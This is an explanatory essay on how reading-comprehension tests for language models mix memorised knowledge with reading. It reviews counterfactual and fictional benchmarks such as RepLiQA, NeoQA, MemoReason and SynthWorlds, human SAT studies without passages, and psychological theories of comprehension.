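Accepting every passage can be dangerous. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of clinical trials with made-up words, unrelated medicines, everyday objects or poisons, and asked nine models how well the treatments had worked. The models mostly answered as if the evidence were sound, even when the treatment was heroin or mustard gas. One model reasoned that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers was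 on average less than 13 percentage points higher with the false treatments than with the real ones.

Many of those answers were correct as reading comprehension because they matched the altered reports, but they were terrible medical advice. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when a model should reject what a passage says. A test can at least make its own standard clear by telling the model to answer only from the passage, even if the passage is wrong. An answer from memory is then an error, even if there are good reasons to doubt the text.

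The grader also has to judge answers against the passage. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked an answer wrong for repeating this advice. A grader that relies on its own knowledge can therefore penalise a model for reading correctly.

Finally, a model that follows an altered passage may not rely on the original one to the same extent. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) examined three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and identified one pattern of internal activity associated with using the passage and another associated with using memory. As the models reached their final answers, the passage pattern was stronger when the two sources conflicted, but the memory pattern was stronger when they agreed. These patterns are only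 an indirect measure of what produced an answer. If the measure is accurate, though, a conflict test could overstate how much a model relies on the passage in an ordinary test, where the passage usually agrees with what the model has learned.

Replacing a single answer also leaves other clues in place, such as "Illinois" in the passage about David Soul. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the whole passage or, as Tighidet and colleagues did, by replacing its names, dates and numbers together.

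## How do models read passages whose content they cannot have memorised?

Test designers have tried several ways to make memorised facts useless. They have replaced names with codes, used newly written text, paid people to invent documents, had a language model invent them, and rewritten real passages with invented names and numbers. Each method also changes the test in other ways that can affect a model's score.

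### Hiding the names

The CNN/Daily Mail test, which Hermann and colleagues built in 2015, uses codes instead of names, so a passage might mention a politician only as "entity7". The codes have to change from one passage to the next, or a model could learn facts about entity7 too.

Codes also remove legitimate clues. A name usually shows whether it belongs to a person or a city, and a first name often helps a reader work out whom "she" refers to. The codes leave the rest of the text unchanged, so "entity7 was the first person to walk on the Moon" still identifies Neil Armstrong. A model trained on ordinary text has seen few passages with such codes, so it may do worse just because they look unfamiliar.

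### Using text written after training

Passages about recent events read naturally without editing, but newer models may have memorised their content. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes held between June 2022 and September 2024, without any articles. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply for questions from around March 2023, several months before December 2023, which OpenAI gives as the end of its training data. The researchers suspect that developers state these dates cautiously and that a model's knowledge from some sources ends earlier.

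GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 25% expected from random guessing even on questions about events after its training, probably because common sense rules out some of the options.

New subjects can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. *Surfer100* (Li, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested models on writing a Wikipedia page's opening paragraph from web sources. The researchers collected the 10,000 newest pages because the models had trained on older ones, but they found enough web material for only about 1,000. A model called BART scored 43.3 on the usual pages and 36.0 on the new ones, on a measure of how closely a text matches a reference. The researchers thought the likely cause of the lower score was that the web had less information about new topics.

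### Paying people to invent documents

For *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the software company ServiceNow commissioned documents about people, places and events that don't exist. Between 80 and 90 people in India wrote the 17,954 documents, which are about 1,000 words each and cover 17 topics, including company policies, local news and regional folklore. One document reports a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University" on 15 October 2023.

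Each document has five questions, 89,770 in total. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of the document, so some questions have no answer in the full text. Other workers then answered from the document alone, marked the paragraph they had used, and labelled about 20% of the questions unanswerable.

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on RepLiQA and compared the results with those on TriviaQA. They measured recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Without the documents, the six models they tested did poorly on RepLiQA. On TriviaQA, the same six did about as well without the Wikipedia passages as with them, and the two GPT models did slightly better without. This is good evidence that a model needs the document to answer a RepLiQA question, and that these six models' TriviaQA scores are a very poor measure of reading comprehension.

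Even when given the documents, most models had lower recall on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. Recall for Cohere's Command R+ was about half its TriviaQA level, while Claude 3 Sonnet and two other models had about the same recall on both. The researchers concluded that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they are given.

The two datasets differ too much for the comparison to support that. TriviaQA answers are mostly names, while a RepLiQA answer can be a phrase or a sentence. One RepLiQA reference answer is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University", so a model that replied "a ransomware attack" would lose credit for leaving out the university. RepLiQA could therefore be harder than TriviaQA even for a model that had memorised nothing.

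Comparing models of different sizes is more informative, because they answer the same questions. Larger models generally did better on TriviaQA, with or without passages. On RepLiQA the results were mixed, and GPT-3.5 beat the larger GPT-4o. Some of the larger models' apparent advantage in reading may therefore be better recall, at least among these models from 2024.

### Having a model invent the news

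Having people write thousands of documents is slow, so Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write NeoQA, a set of 15 fictional storylines with ten events each and 1,800 news articles about them. They checked the invented names against Wikipedia. To reduce the chance that GPT-4o would retell a real story under new names, they had it propose several incompatible next events at each step and picked one at random.

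Many of the questions require facts from two events. In one storyline, a blogger named Selvia Renek publishes an investigation under the hashtag #SourcingScandal and later doubts whether a certification programme will be robust enough. One question asks what the author of the #SourcingScandal investigation doubted about the programme. To answer it, a reader has to find out who wrote the investigation from one article and what she thought of the programme from another.

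The models chose from seven options, including that the question could not be answered. Glockner and colleagues also removed articles containing facts needed to answer some questions, and wrote other questions that rested on a false assumption or asked for a detail that no article gives.

They tested seven open models, all with up to 32 billion parameters except Phi-3.5 MoE, which has more in total. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, answered about 74% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only about 42% of the unanswerable ones. For example, if an article linking Renek to the investigation was missing, a model would often still choose the answer about robustness. On questions with this kind of gap, 70–91% of the models' errors were the answer that would have been right with all the articles. Even when invented content prevents a model from recalling the answer, the model can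 still match the question to the most similar sentence.

Models can still guess some answers without reading the passage when the events in it are invented. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 250 four-option questions about invented events, without the articles. It scored 24.4% on questions about the length of time between events, as expected from chance, but 53.6% on questions that combine two facts, more than double the chance level.

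The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions or options. They suspect that GPT-4 Turbo did well because a related model, GPT-4o, had written the test, so the correct options resembled what GPT-4 Turbo would have written. GPT-4o also screened the questions, and the researchers removed the 42.5% that it couldn't answer from the facts it had used to write them. This removed faulty questions, but probably also some valid but difficult ones. A score on generated news therefore needs a comparison score without the articles, just as a score on Wikipedia does.

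### Giving the same question about real and invented facts

Measuring how much familiar content helps requires real and invented passages that are equally difficult. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the text into Chinese and back to change its wording, and had people check the result. GPT-4's exact-match score was 53.1% on new two-step questions about these passages and 69.9% on questions from HotpotQA. The researchers concluded that scores on Wikipedia tests are inflated, possibly because models have memorised the content.

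Tighidet and colleagues point out that this comparison used different passages and questions for the real and altered text. The altered set may have been harder, which alone could explain the whole gap. A closer comparison in CofCA supports part of this criticism. Wu and colleagues altered another 300 passages from HotpotQA itself, and GPT-4's score fell from 71.4% to 65.6% when they replaced the key words, and to 63.5% when they also changed the wording. The drop from replacing key words was about 6 points, compared with 17 in the main comparison.

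CofCA also tested the steps behind each answer, using passages whose facts the models could not have memorised. On the altered two-step questions, GPT-4 answered both steps and the final question correctly 36.3% of the time. Another 8% of the time, it got the final answer right but at least one step wrong. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 13.3% and 17.7%, so more than half of its correct final answers came without the correct steps.

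Tighidet and colleagues designed MemoReason, published in September 2026, to change only the familiar content of a text. They chose 100 texts on well-known subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, with some news reports. For each text and its questions, they made ten fictitious versions, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones and leaving the rest of the wording unchanged.

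Careless replacement would make the counterparts nonsensical, so each text has rules. If a report gives fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, a counterpart may change all three numbers, but the injured and dead must add up to the total casualties. Dates have to stay in the same order, and numbers have to stay fairly close to the real ones so that nobody lives to 800, for example. A program picks numbers that satisfy all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and the researchers checked that they didn't already exist on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web.

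Claude also drafted the questions and rules, which 15 people then checked. They corrected almost half of the questions or answers, and the work took about 200 hours.

Each text has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200. Three of the 12 ask for a fact stated in the text. The other nine require reasoning, with three on arithmetic, three on dates and durations, and three on other kinds of inference. Within each of these four types, one question has an answer that changes in the counterparts, one has an answer that stays the same, and one can't be answered from the text.

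In one published example, a model reads a passage about Velanthor, a fictional country, and has to work out how many years passed between its liberation in 1938 and the founding of its current system of government in 1949. The passage closely follows Wikipedia's introduction to France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958. The answer is 14 years for France and 11 for Velanthor. OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both.

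### How much accuracy fell

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. The first two columns of figures cover all the questions, while the third covers only the 300 reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Real passages, % correct | Fictitious counterparts, % correct | Change on reasoning questions with a new answer, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | −7.8 |
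| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | −6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | −6.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | −7.8 |

The drops of 6.5 to 8.1 points in the last column are all statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, lost only 3.37 points over all questions, but its error rate rose by 78%, from 4.33% to 7.70%.

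Accuracy generally fell most, by 7.4 to 15.7 points, on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or dates. The researchers suggest that arithmetic questions follow patterns that models have practised on many other tests. Even when the models only had to find a stated fact, accuracy fell in all nine if the fact had changed, though the drop was significant in only six.

On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, the change ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. Of the questions Claude answered correctly about the real passages, it got 5.5% wrong when asked about the counterparts. Some errors went the other way, since 2.1% of the questions it answered correctly about the counterparts were ones it had missed on the real passages.

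More reasoning before answering didn't remove the difference. GPT-OSS 20B has three settings for reasoning effort.

| GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning effort | Real passages, % | Fictitious counterparts, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Medium effort gave the best results on both real and fictitious passages. The difference between the two was slightly larger at medium and high effort than at low effort, but not significantly. The pattern was similar for OLMo 3. On reasoning questions, the version trained to reason before answering beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on real passages and 12.6 on fictitious ones.

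Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names, dates and numbers, which creates knowledge conflicts, such as a real person with an invented date of birth. If conflict did more harm than unfamiliarity, accuracy should be lowest in these mixed passages and recover once everything is invented. It recovered only slightly. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 91.88% with 80% of the items replaced, then rose to 92.30% with all of them replaced. In six of the seven models tested, the recovery was between 0.42 and 0.87 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the loss remained when the passage had no familiar names left for the new facts to contradict.

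### Why few copied answers don't prove reading

The researchers report that when models failed reasoning questions about the fictitious counterparts, they gave the real passage's answer, such as 14 years for Velanthor, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that models seldom recall a stored answer instead of reasoning.

These percentages make copying look rarer than it was. According to an appendix, the researchers calculated a rate for each question and then averaged the rates, counting a question as zero if the model never failed it. Claude's average of 2.01% over 300 questions is equivalent to about six questions' worth of copied answers (0.0201 × 300). Since each question has ten counterparts, that could be anywhere from about 6 to 60 of Claude's 325 failures, or 2% to 19%. Even at 19%, copying would be a minor cause of failure, but not necessarily a negligible one.

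There is a more basic problem with using this rate to judge how models answer questions about real passages. A model can recall when France was liberated only if something prompts it to, and the name "Velanthor" doesn't. The sentence structure might, since people who know the Wikipedia article may recognise it, but it is a much weaker prompt than the real name. The model would therefore probably give few copied answers once the real names were removed, even if it had relied heavily on memory when they were there.

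Tighidet and colleagues tested this by keeping the real names and changing only the dates and numbers. Across four models, the rate of copied answers was 2.0% to 3.2%, less than one percentage point higher than with invented names in each case. Claude's rate rose from 2.0% with invented names to 2.8% with real ones, so by the same calculation at most 28% of its failures were copies. Familiar names therefore did not often lead the models to give the old answer, which fits other evidence that current models usually follow a passage that contradicts what they have learned.

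But these passages still conflict with the model's memory, whereas on an ordinary Wikipedia passage a model could use both its memory and the text. Suppose a model partly recalls that France was liberated in 1944 and uses this to check the date it finds in the passage. With Velanthor, it has no memory to check against, so it picks the wrong date from the passage and answers 9. The copying rate stays at zero because the model hasn't copied the real answer, even though memory helped it answer the original question correctly.

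Models can also use memorised knowledge for a step in their reasoning. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had models move from one page to another by following links, as a person might on Wikipedia. One model that had to reach a page about the Brussels area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page the model had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it mentioned at least one name from outside the pages it had visited in 48% of its steps. When it could see the full text of each page, it did so in 35%. A model that takes this kind of shortcut on a reading comprehension test could fail on a fictitious version of the test without ever giving the real-world answer.

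### Are invented names harder to read?

MemoReason's invented names include "Tarvien Molquesp". Models usually split an unfamiliar name into several tokens, which may make the name harder to track or reproduce, regardless of what the model knows about the real person.

Earlier experiments suggest that strange names make passages harder for models to read. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) took names that appeared in answers and replaced them throughout the passages. The replacements were other names from the same test, names from public databases, or random letters such as "Uqlcs". They tested extractive models, which answer by selecting text from the passage, on the altered passages.

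| BERT-base, exact match, % | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 81.2 | 60.0 | 73.4 |
| Other names from the test | 78.7 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Names from databases | 78.8 | 54.9 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 49.5 | 25.4 |

Replacing names with random letters lowered scores the most on all three tests. Neither a random string nor a name from a database lets the model use memorised facts about the original person or place, so the extra loss with random strings probably comes from how odd they look. SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to fill in longer gaps, scored 51.9% on TriviaQA with random letters, about twice BERT's score. How well a model handles strange names therefore depends partly on its training.

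Scores fell far more for models fine-tuned on TriviaQA than for those fine-tuned on SQuAD, even with ordinary names. Yan and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA's less reliable passages teach a model to choose names it associates with the question. That would be a real effect of memory, but the same scores also reflect the difficulty of reading odd names.

The choice of replacement names also matters. In that experiment, which used people's names from the United States, BERT had the most difficulty with place names. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names into SQuAD passages and found that people's names were particularly hard for models. Larger models did comparatively well.

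Strange names can't explain all of MemoReason's results, however. Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on questions whose answers stay the same, changing either only the names or only the dates and numbers. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points with new names but only 0.6 with new dates and numbers, which could be chance. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B lost a significant 4.5 points with new dates and numbers and an uncertain 1.7 with new names. A year such as 1938 is no harder to read than 1944, so something other than odd spelling must be involved, at least for the Qwen model.

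The smaller drops on questions with unchanged answers also suggest that the counterparts aren't simply hard to read, since these questions use the same strange passages. But these questions may also be easier because anything the model still recalls from the original article after the replacement would lead to the right answer, and because the model doesn't have to write out an invented name.

Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the original names appear in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think. They found no clear relationship between how common the names were and how much accuracy fell when they were changed. One might expect a larger fall for more common names if familiarity comes from seeing names often in training. But all the texts are about well-known subjects, so the test mostly compares famous names with other famous names.

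*SynthWorlds* provides the strongest evidence that invented names don't generally make passages harder for models to read. Gu and colleagues took 161,000 facts from Wikidata and had a language model write roughly 6,300 linked documents in two versions, one with real names and one with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton became "Caleb Ardent", and Toronto became "Metrovale". Related names changed together, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale, and all dates moved by the same amount.

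Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 questions that require facts from several documents and tested six models on them. Without documents, the models had F1 scores of about 20 on questions with real names and almost 0 on those with invented names. When given ten documents, including all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The researchers suggest that memorised knowledge sometimes interfered with the models' use of the documents.

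Two differences between the tests might explain why this result seems to contradict MemoReason. "Caleb Ardent" and "Metrovale" are made of ordinary English parts, while "Molquesp" isn't. The real-name documents in *SynthWorlds* were also new texts, which the language model had first written with invented names, whereas MemoReason uses original Wikipedia introductions that a model may have seen many times in training. Part of the advantage on MemoReason's real passages could therefore come from familiar sentences, which changing the names and dates would disrupt. Neither experiment separates these explanations, but a version of MemoReason with reworded real passages would help to do so.

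Real names gave models an advantage in *SynthWorlds* when the models had to search for the documents themselves. The search program, which relied on a language model, found the right documents less often when the names were invented. Someone who tests searching and reading together could mistake this search problem for a reading problem.

### How long a test stays unseen

A model can't have memorised a newly invented passage, but models can train on the passage once it is published. RepLiQA's designers delayed this by publishing the documents in five parts. The first came out on 12 June 2024, the second that December, and the others in February, April and June 2025. The designers advised users to treat the first part as exposed from late May 2024, before its release, because they had sent it to outside companies' models for testing. All five parts have been on the web since 9 June 2025, so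 models trained on more recent data may have seen any of them.

The questions in MuSiQue, a test released in 2021, were meant to be unanswerable without the supporting text. *SynthWorlds* cites a result in which Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of more than 26 on them without any documents. MuSiQue draws on Wikipedia, so the model may have learned the facts there rather than from the test.

NeoQA encrypts its files so that web crawlers don't collect readable text. This prevents accidental training, but someone could still decrypt the files and deliberately train on them or repost them. MemoReason's files contain a marker string, which keeps them out of training data only if developers filter for it.

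The alternative is to make new passages. RepLiQA's workers took 1 to 1.5 hours to write and annotate each document, excluding research, so replacing the whole collection would take about 18,000 to 27,000 hours. MemoReason took about 200 hours to prepare, and a program can now fill its 100 texts with new names and numbers. *SynthWorlds* is fully automatic and can also select different facts from Wikidata.

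New names and numbers make memorised answers useless. If a model has trained on a published counterpart in which the answer is 11 years, that answer is wrong for a new version with the dates 1931 and 1951, which are 20 years apart. But the model may still have learned that this passage comes with a question about the time between those two events, and which dates to subtract. With only 100 texts, a model could become familiar with all of them in this way. Its score on fresh counterparts would then rise closer to its score on the real passages, even if it had become no better at reading other texts.

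Writing entirely new passages avoids this, but makes scores from different years harder to compare, because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Glockner and colleagues raise this objection to tests that keep adding recent news. Testers can compare older and newer models by running both on the same new passages, as long as the older models are still available.

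## Should prior knowledge count against comprehension?

Test designers invent passages to measure reading without the help of memory. Whether that is the right thing to measure depends on what comprehension means, which researchers disagree about.

On one view, comprehending a passage means getting the answer from it, so a correct answer is no evidence of comprehension if the reader would have given it without the passage. In *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, a report for the US Navy, Sorrells and Britton (1997) reason that if people can beat chance without reading the passage, the test must be measuring something besides reading comprehension.

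Sorrells and Britton also describe the other view, that people understand a text partly by connecting it to what they already know. Its supporters argue that learning consists mostly of connecting new information to old, so nobody can or should separate comprehension from prior knowledge. If they are right, a test that excluded prior knowledge would measure something narrower, such as the ability to find a statement and repeat it.

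*Measuring AI Reasoning* uses "comprehension" in yet another sense, to mean that a model answers from learned associations between words and can cope with changes in wording, rather than reciting a memorised text. A model could show comprehension in this sense without being given a passage.

### Reading tests without the passages

Psychologists tested people on reading questions without the passages long before anyone tested language models this way. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students, using questions from the SAT, the main US college admissions test. Students scored well above chance without the passages. According to the Roanoke Times editorial *Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test* (1991), they got 38% right, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. They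 got 43% right on a planned new version of the test.

Some of those correct answers were still lucky guesses. Suppose the students knew or worked out a share k of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. Then

k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.38,

which gives k = 22.5%. For the new version, k is about 29%.

Students who did better without the passages also tended to have higher SAT verbal scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard for ordinary test takers too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the scores depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages. A scientist at the College Board, which runs the SAT, replied that reading comprehension is "a broad skill" that includes getting meaning from the questions and answer options.

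*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) gives some support to that reply. Powers and Wilson gave students with good verbal skills at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, then asked how they had chosen their answers. The most common strategies, which also worked best, were looking for answers consistent with the other questions and using the whole set of questions to reconstruct the theme of the missing passage. But the passages still helped. Education Week (1994) reports that the 350 students did worse than 10,000 others who had taken the test normally, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions.

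The SAT results are weaker evidence about prior knowledge than they first appear, because much of the students' success probably came from reasoning about the questions. A model that gets one question at a time, with no answer options, can't reason this way.

Freedle and Kostin objected in 1994 that students who can answer without a passage probably don't do so when they have one. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's side, reports that they used 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions to predict how hard each question was. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. This suggests that students do use the passages, but it can't show how a particular student reached a particular answer. Closed-book tests of language models have the same limitation.

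Freedle and Kostin thought that better evidence would come from checking whether high scorers had formed a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton tried something close to this with 347 Air Force recruits, who read 16 technical and scientific passages. The recruits answered multiple-choice questions and took a test of how they connected the main concepts in each passage, which the researchers scored by comparison with two experts. The two tests measured very similar things, which supports using multiple-choice questions. But both also predicted the recruits' subject knowledge and general ability, so even a test meant to measure understanding more directly didn't separate it from knowledge.

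The College Board's revision doesn't seem to have settled the matter. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reports that people still did much better than chance on the new test without its passages, and judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed.

A score that mixes comprehension with prior knowledge can still be useful. Sorrells and Britton suggest that multiple-choice reading tests may predict later test results well because they also measure accumulated knowledge and skill at taking tests. A college that only wants to predict grades might not mind this mixture, but it would be a problem for a teacher who wants to know why a pupil reads badly.

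### How readers combine text and knowledge

The psychologist Walter Kintsch developed the construction–integration model, an influential account of reading. Kintsch (2005) describes its two processes in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*. In construction, the reader forms simple ideas from the words of the text, and these bring to mind related knowledge, relevant or not. In integration, ideas that fit together strengthen one another, and those that don't fit the context fade.

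Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* distinguishes two results of reading a text. The textbase is the meaning the text expresses. The situation model is the reader's picture of what the text describes, and it usually requires prior knowledge. In one example, a text explains that blood can flow from the atria of the heart down into the ventricles because there are openings in the walls between them. A reader with only a textbase could repeat this and report that it was about valves. To work out how the heart functions, the reader also has to know how the chambers are arranged, either from earlier in the text or from memory.

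Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) note that many researchers had come to equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model. If those researchers are right, a test that allowed no prior knowledge could hardly measure understanding.

But Kintsch writes that prior knowledge dominates only in "degenerate cases", because the text strongly constrains how people interpret it. A reader who would give the same answer regardless of the passage would therefore be a poor example of comprehension on his account too.

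A classic experiment by Bransford and Johnson shows how much a reader can miss without the right knowledge. *Some context on context* (Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn, 2020) reproduces one of its passages, which describes sorting things into piles and warns against doing too many at once. The words are all familiar, but the passage is baffling until the reader learns that it is about washing clothes. Students given another passage understood and remembered more of it if they saw a picture of the scene beforehand than if they saw it afterwards or not at all.

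### The baseball experiment

The best-known study of knowledge and reading, *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988), tested 624 pupils at an American middle school on their knowledge of baseball. The researchers chose 64, in four groups of 16, who were above the 70th or below the 30th percentile in both baseball knowledge and reading comprehension.

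Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, split into five parts. After each part, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to act out what had happened, then retold it. The researchers had divided the text into 197 simple ideas and counted how many each pupil recalled.

| Average number of ideas recalled, out of 197 | High baseball knowledge | Low baseball knowledge |
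|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who didn't. Reading ability had no significant effect across the eight measures combined, and Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge of a subject could compensate for generally poor reading.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn accept that baseball knowledge helped, which they find unsurprising, but reject the conclusion about reading ability. Failing to detect an effect doesn't show there was none, since 16 pupils per group were too few to detect a modest one. The researchers also excluded the weakest readers by requiring a vocabulary score above the 30th percentile. Pupils could ask for help with unfamiliar words, which would have further reduced good readers' advantage.

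The published figures suggest that reading ability did matter for retelling. Good readers recalled about 18.9 more ideas on average, and with 32 pupils at each reading level and a variance of 791.5 within the groups, the standard error of that difference is

√(791.5 × (1/32 + 1/32)) ≈ 7.0.

A difference of 2.7 standard errors would have been significant if retelling had been the only measure. Retelling was one of eight measures, so the difference is only moderate evidence, but it is a reason not to cite the study as proof that knowledge matters and reading skill doesn't.

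Other studies have also found that prior knowledge helps. Recht and Leslie cite an earlier experiment in which adults of equal reading ability listened to an account of half an inning of baseball, and those who knew more about the game recalled more. They also cite a study of third-graders in which good and poor readers recalled a familiar text equally well, but the poor readers did worse on an unfamiliar one.

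### Knowledge that interprets and knowledge that answers

Knowing the rules of baseball helped the pupils follow the passage, but they still had to read it to find out what happened in the half inning. By contrast, a model that has already memorised whom the United States fought in the First World War can answer a question about it without reading the passage.

Kintsch and Rawson give an example of knowledge that helps a reader interpret a sentence: "Scott stood watching while Henry fell down some stairs. He ran for a doctor." Most readers conclude that Scott ran, because someone who has just fallen downstairs probably can't. But knowledge about stairs and doctors would not produce the name "Scott" without the text, and the same knowledge would lead to "Henry" if the two names changed places.

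By contrast, a reader who knows what makes rain fall can answer "gravity" without the passage about precipitation. A reader relying on this knowledge would give the same answer even if the passage gave a different cause. Altered passages can therefore distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, just as they help distinguish reading from recall.

People also answer from memory when they have a text in front of them. *Learning New Information from Text* found that both average and poor readers were better at learning something completely new than at correcting a mistaken belief. When the text contradicted what they thought they knew, they tended to answer from prior knowledge.

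Some questions require both the text and prior knowledge. Kintsch describes a short story about a trip to a grocery store and imagines adding that the woman "was surprised by how much she had to pay". If asked where she paid, most readers would say at the checkout, though this isn't stated in the story. They use their knowledge of shops to answer, but they need the story to know that she is in one. The QuAIL test has a separate category for such questions, which a reader can answer confidently by combining the text with common knowledge.

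Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, accept much of both views. They define comprehension as creating a situation model that best explains the text and the reader's background knowledge. But they want questions whose answers depend on the particular text, and suggest asking the same question about several versions of a passage. To test reading without factual knowledge, they recommend using fictional situations.

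This combination makes sense if test designers remove only the knowledge that supplies answers, which can be hard to do. Sorrells and Britton point out that texts on obscure subjects reduce the advantage of prior knowledge but may reveal less about how people read in ordinary life.

### The skills that reading tests target

Many test designers claim to measure particular reading skills, but they label these skills so differently that their tests are hard to compare. Rogers and colleagues propose five dimensions for describing what a question requires.

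| Dimension | What the reader has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and manipulating input | Understand words and numbers and work with them | Work out whom "he" refers to |
| Inference | Judge how well the evidence supports a conclusion | Separate what must be true from what is likely |
| Retrieval | Decide whether there is an answer and where to look | Notice that the passage doesn't give a date |
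| World modelling | Build a picture of the situation described | Keep track of which character knows a secret |
| Multi-step reasoning | Combine several steps | Find an actor who meets three conditions |

One question can involve several of these five dimensions, so they are not types of question. In one of their examples, John wears white and Mary wears black, and the question is who wears darker clothes. The reader has to understand the word "darker", know that black is darker than white, and draw the conclusion. The reader can learn what John and Mary are wearing only from the text.

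Rogers and colleagues also separate factual knowledge, such as Dante's birthplace, from world knowledge, such as the colour of bananas. They expect an ordinary reader to have plenty of world knowledge but not to know every fact. Test writers can therefore remove familiar facts and still reasonably expect readers to know about bananas, stairs and doctors.

The two views of comprehension conflict most directly over retrieval. In SQuAD, answers should come only from the passage. But Rogers and colleagues define an unanswerable question more generally, as one that readers can't answer with all the information available to them. For a model that has memorised much of Wikipedia, that information includes a great deal outside the passage. If the passage omits Dante's birthplace, "Florence" is still a good answer to a general question about where he was born, but it is wrong in a test that requires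 the model to notice the omission.

A label such as "inference" describes the skill the designers meant to test, which a model may not use. Rogers and colleagues warn that a question about a pronoun may contain a word that, throughout the dataset, happens to appear in questions whose correct answer is the first option. A model could then choose correctly without working out whom the pronoun refers to. Whether a question requires a skill depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the question.

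### Contracts, medical records and general questions

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) argues that designers too often begin with questions that seem difficult. It recommends first working out what a system needs to understand for a given use. For stories, this includes where and when things happen, what causes them and why the characters act as they do.

The same question can serve different purposes. Rogers and colleagues mention a SQuAD question about which programme at the University of Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree. In SQuAD, it tests whether a model can find the answer in a paragraph. A prospective student who asked it would want the current answer from any reliable source, even if an old paragraph gave a different one.

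When a question is about what a contract says, the text has to take precedence over what the model learned in training. Suppose a tenancy agreement requires 45 days' notice, while most agreements in the training data require 30. If the tenant asks how much notice the agreement requires, the answer is 45 days. If the agreement doesn't mention pets, the model should report that rather than assume the usual rule. Answering still requires knowing what "tenant" and "notice" mean, so a test that replaced these terms with invented words would remove knowledge that the task depends on. To answer whether the notice period is legal, the model should look beyond the agreement.

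The same distinction applies to medical records. If a record lists 50 mg of a medicine that doctors normally prescribe at 5 mg, the answer to "What dose does the record give?" is 50 mg. A useful assistant would also warn that this may be an error, but it shouldn't silently change the dose to 5 mg.

A suitable test for these uses would contain unusual details, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. It would also need questions that the document doesn't answer, like those Tighidet and colleagues include in MemoReason. As in tests with altered passages, answers should be marked only against the document.

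For general questions, a test of this kind would penalise a model for knowing things. Someone who asks when France was liberated needs a correct date, whether it comes from memory, a search or a passage. A test of general question answering should therefore grade answers on whether they are true and let the model use every source it normally has. It should include some outdated or mistaken passages, to check whether the model can recognise them, and reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. It can also keep questions that the model can answer closed-book.

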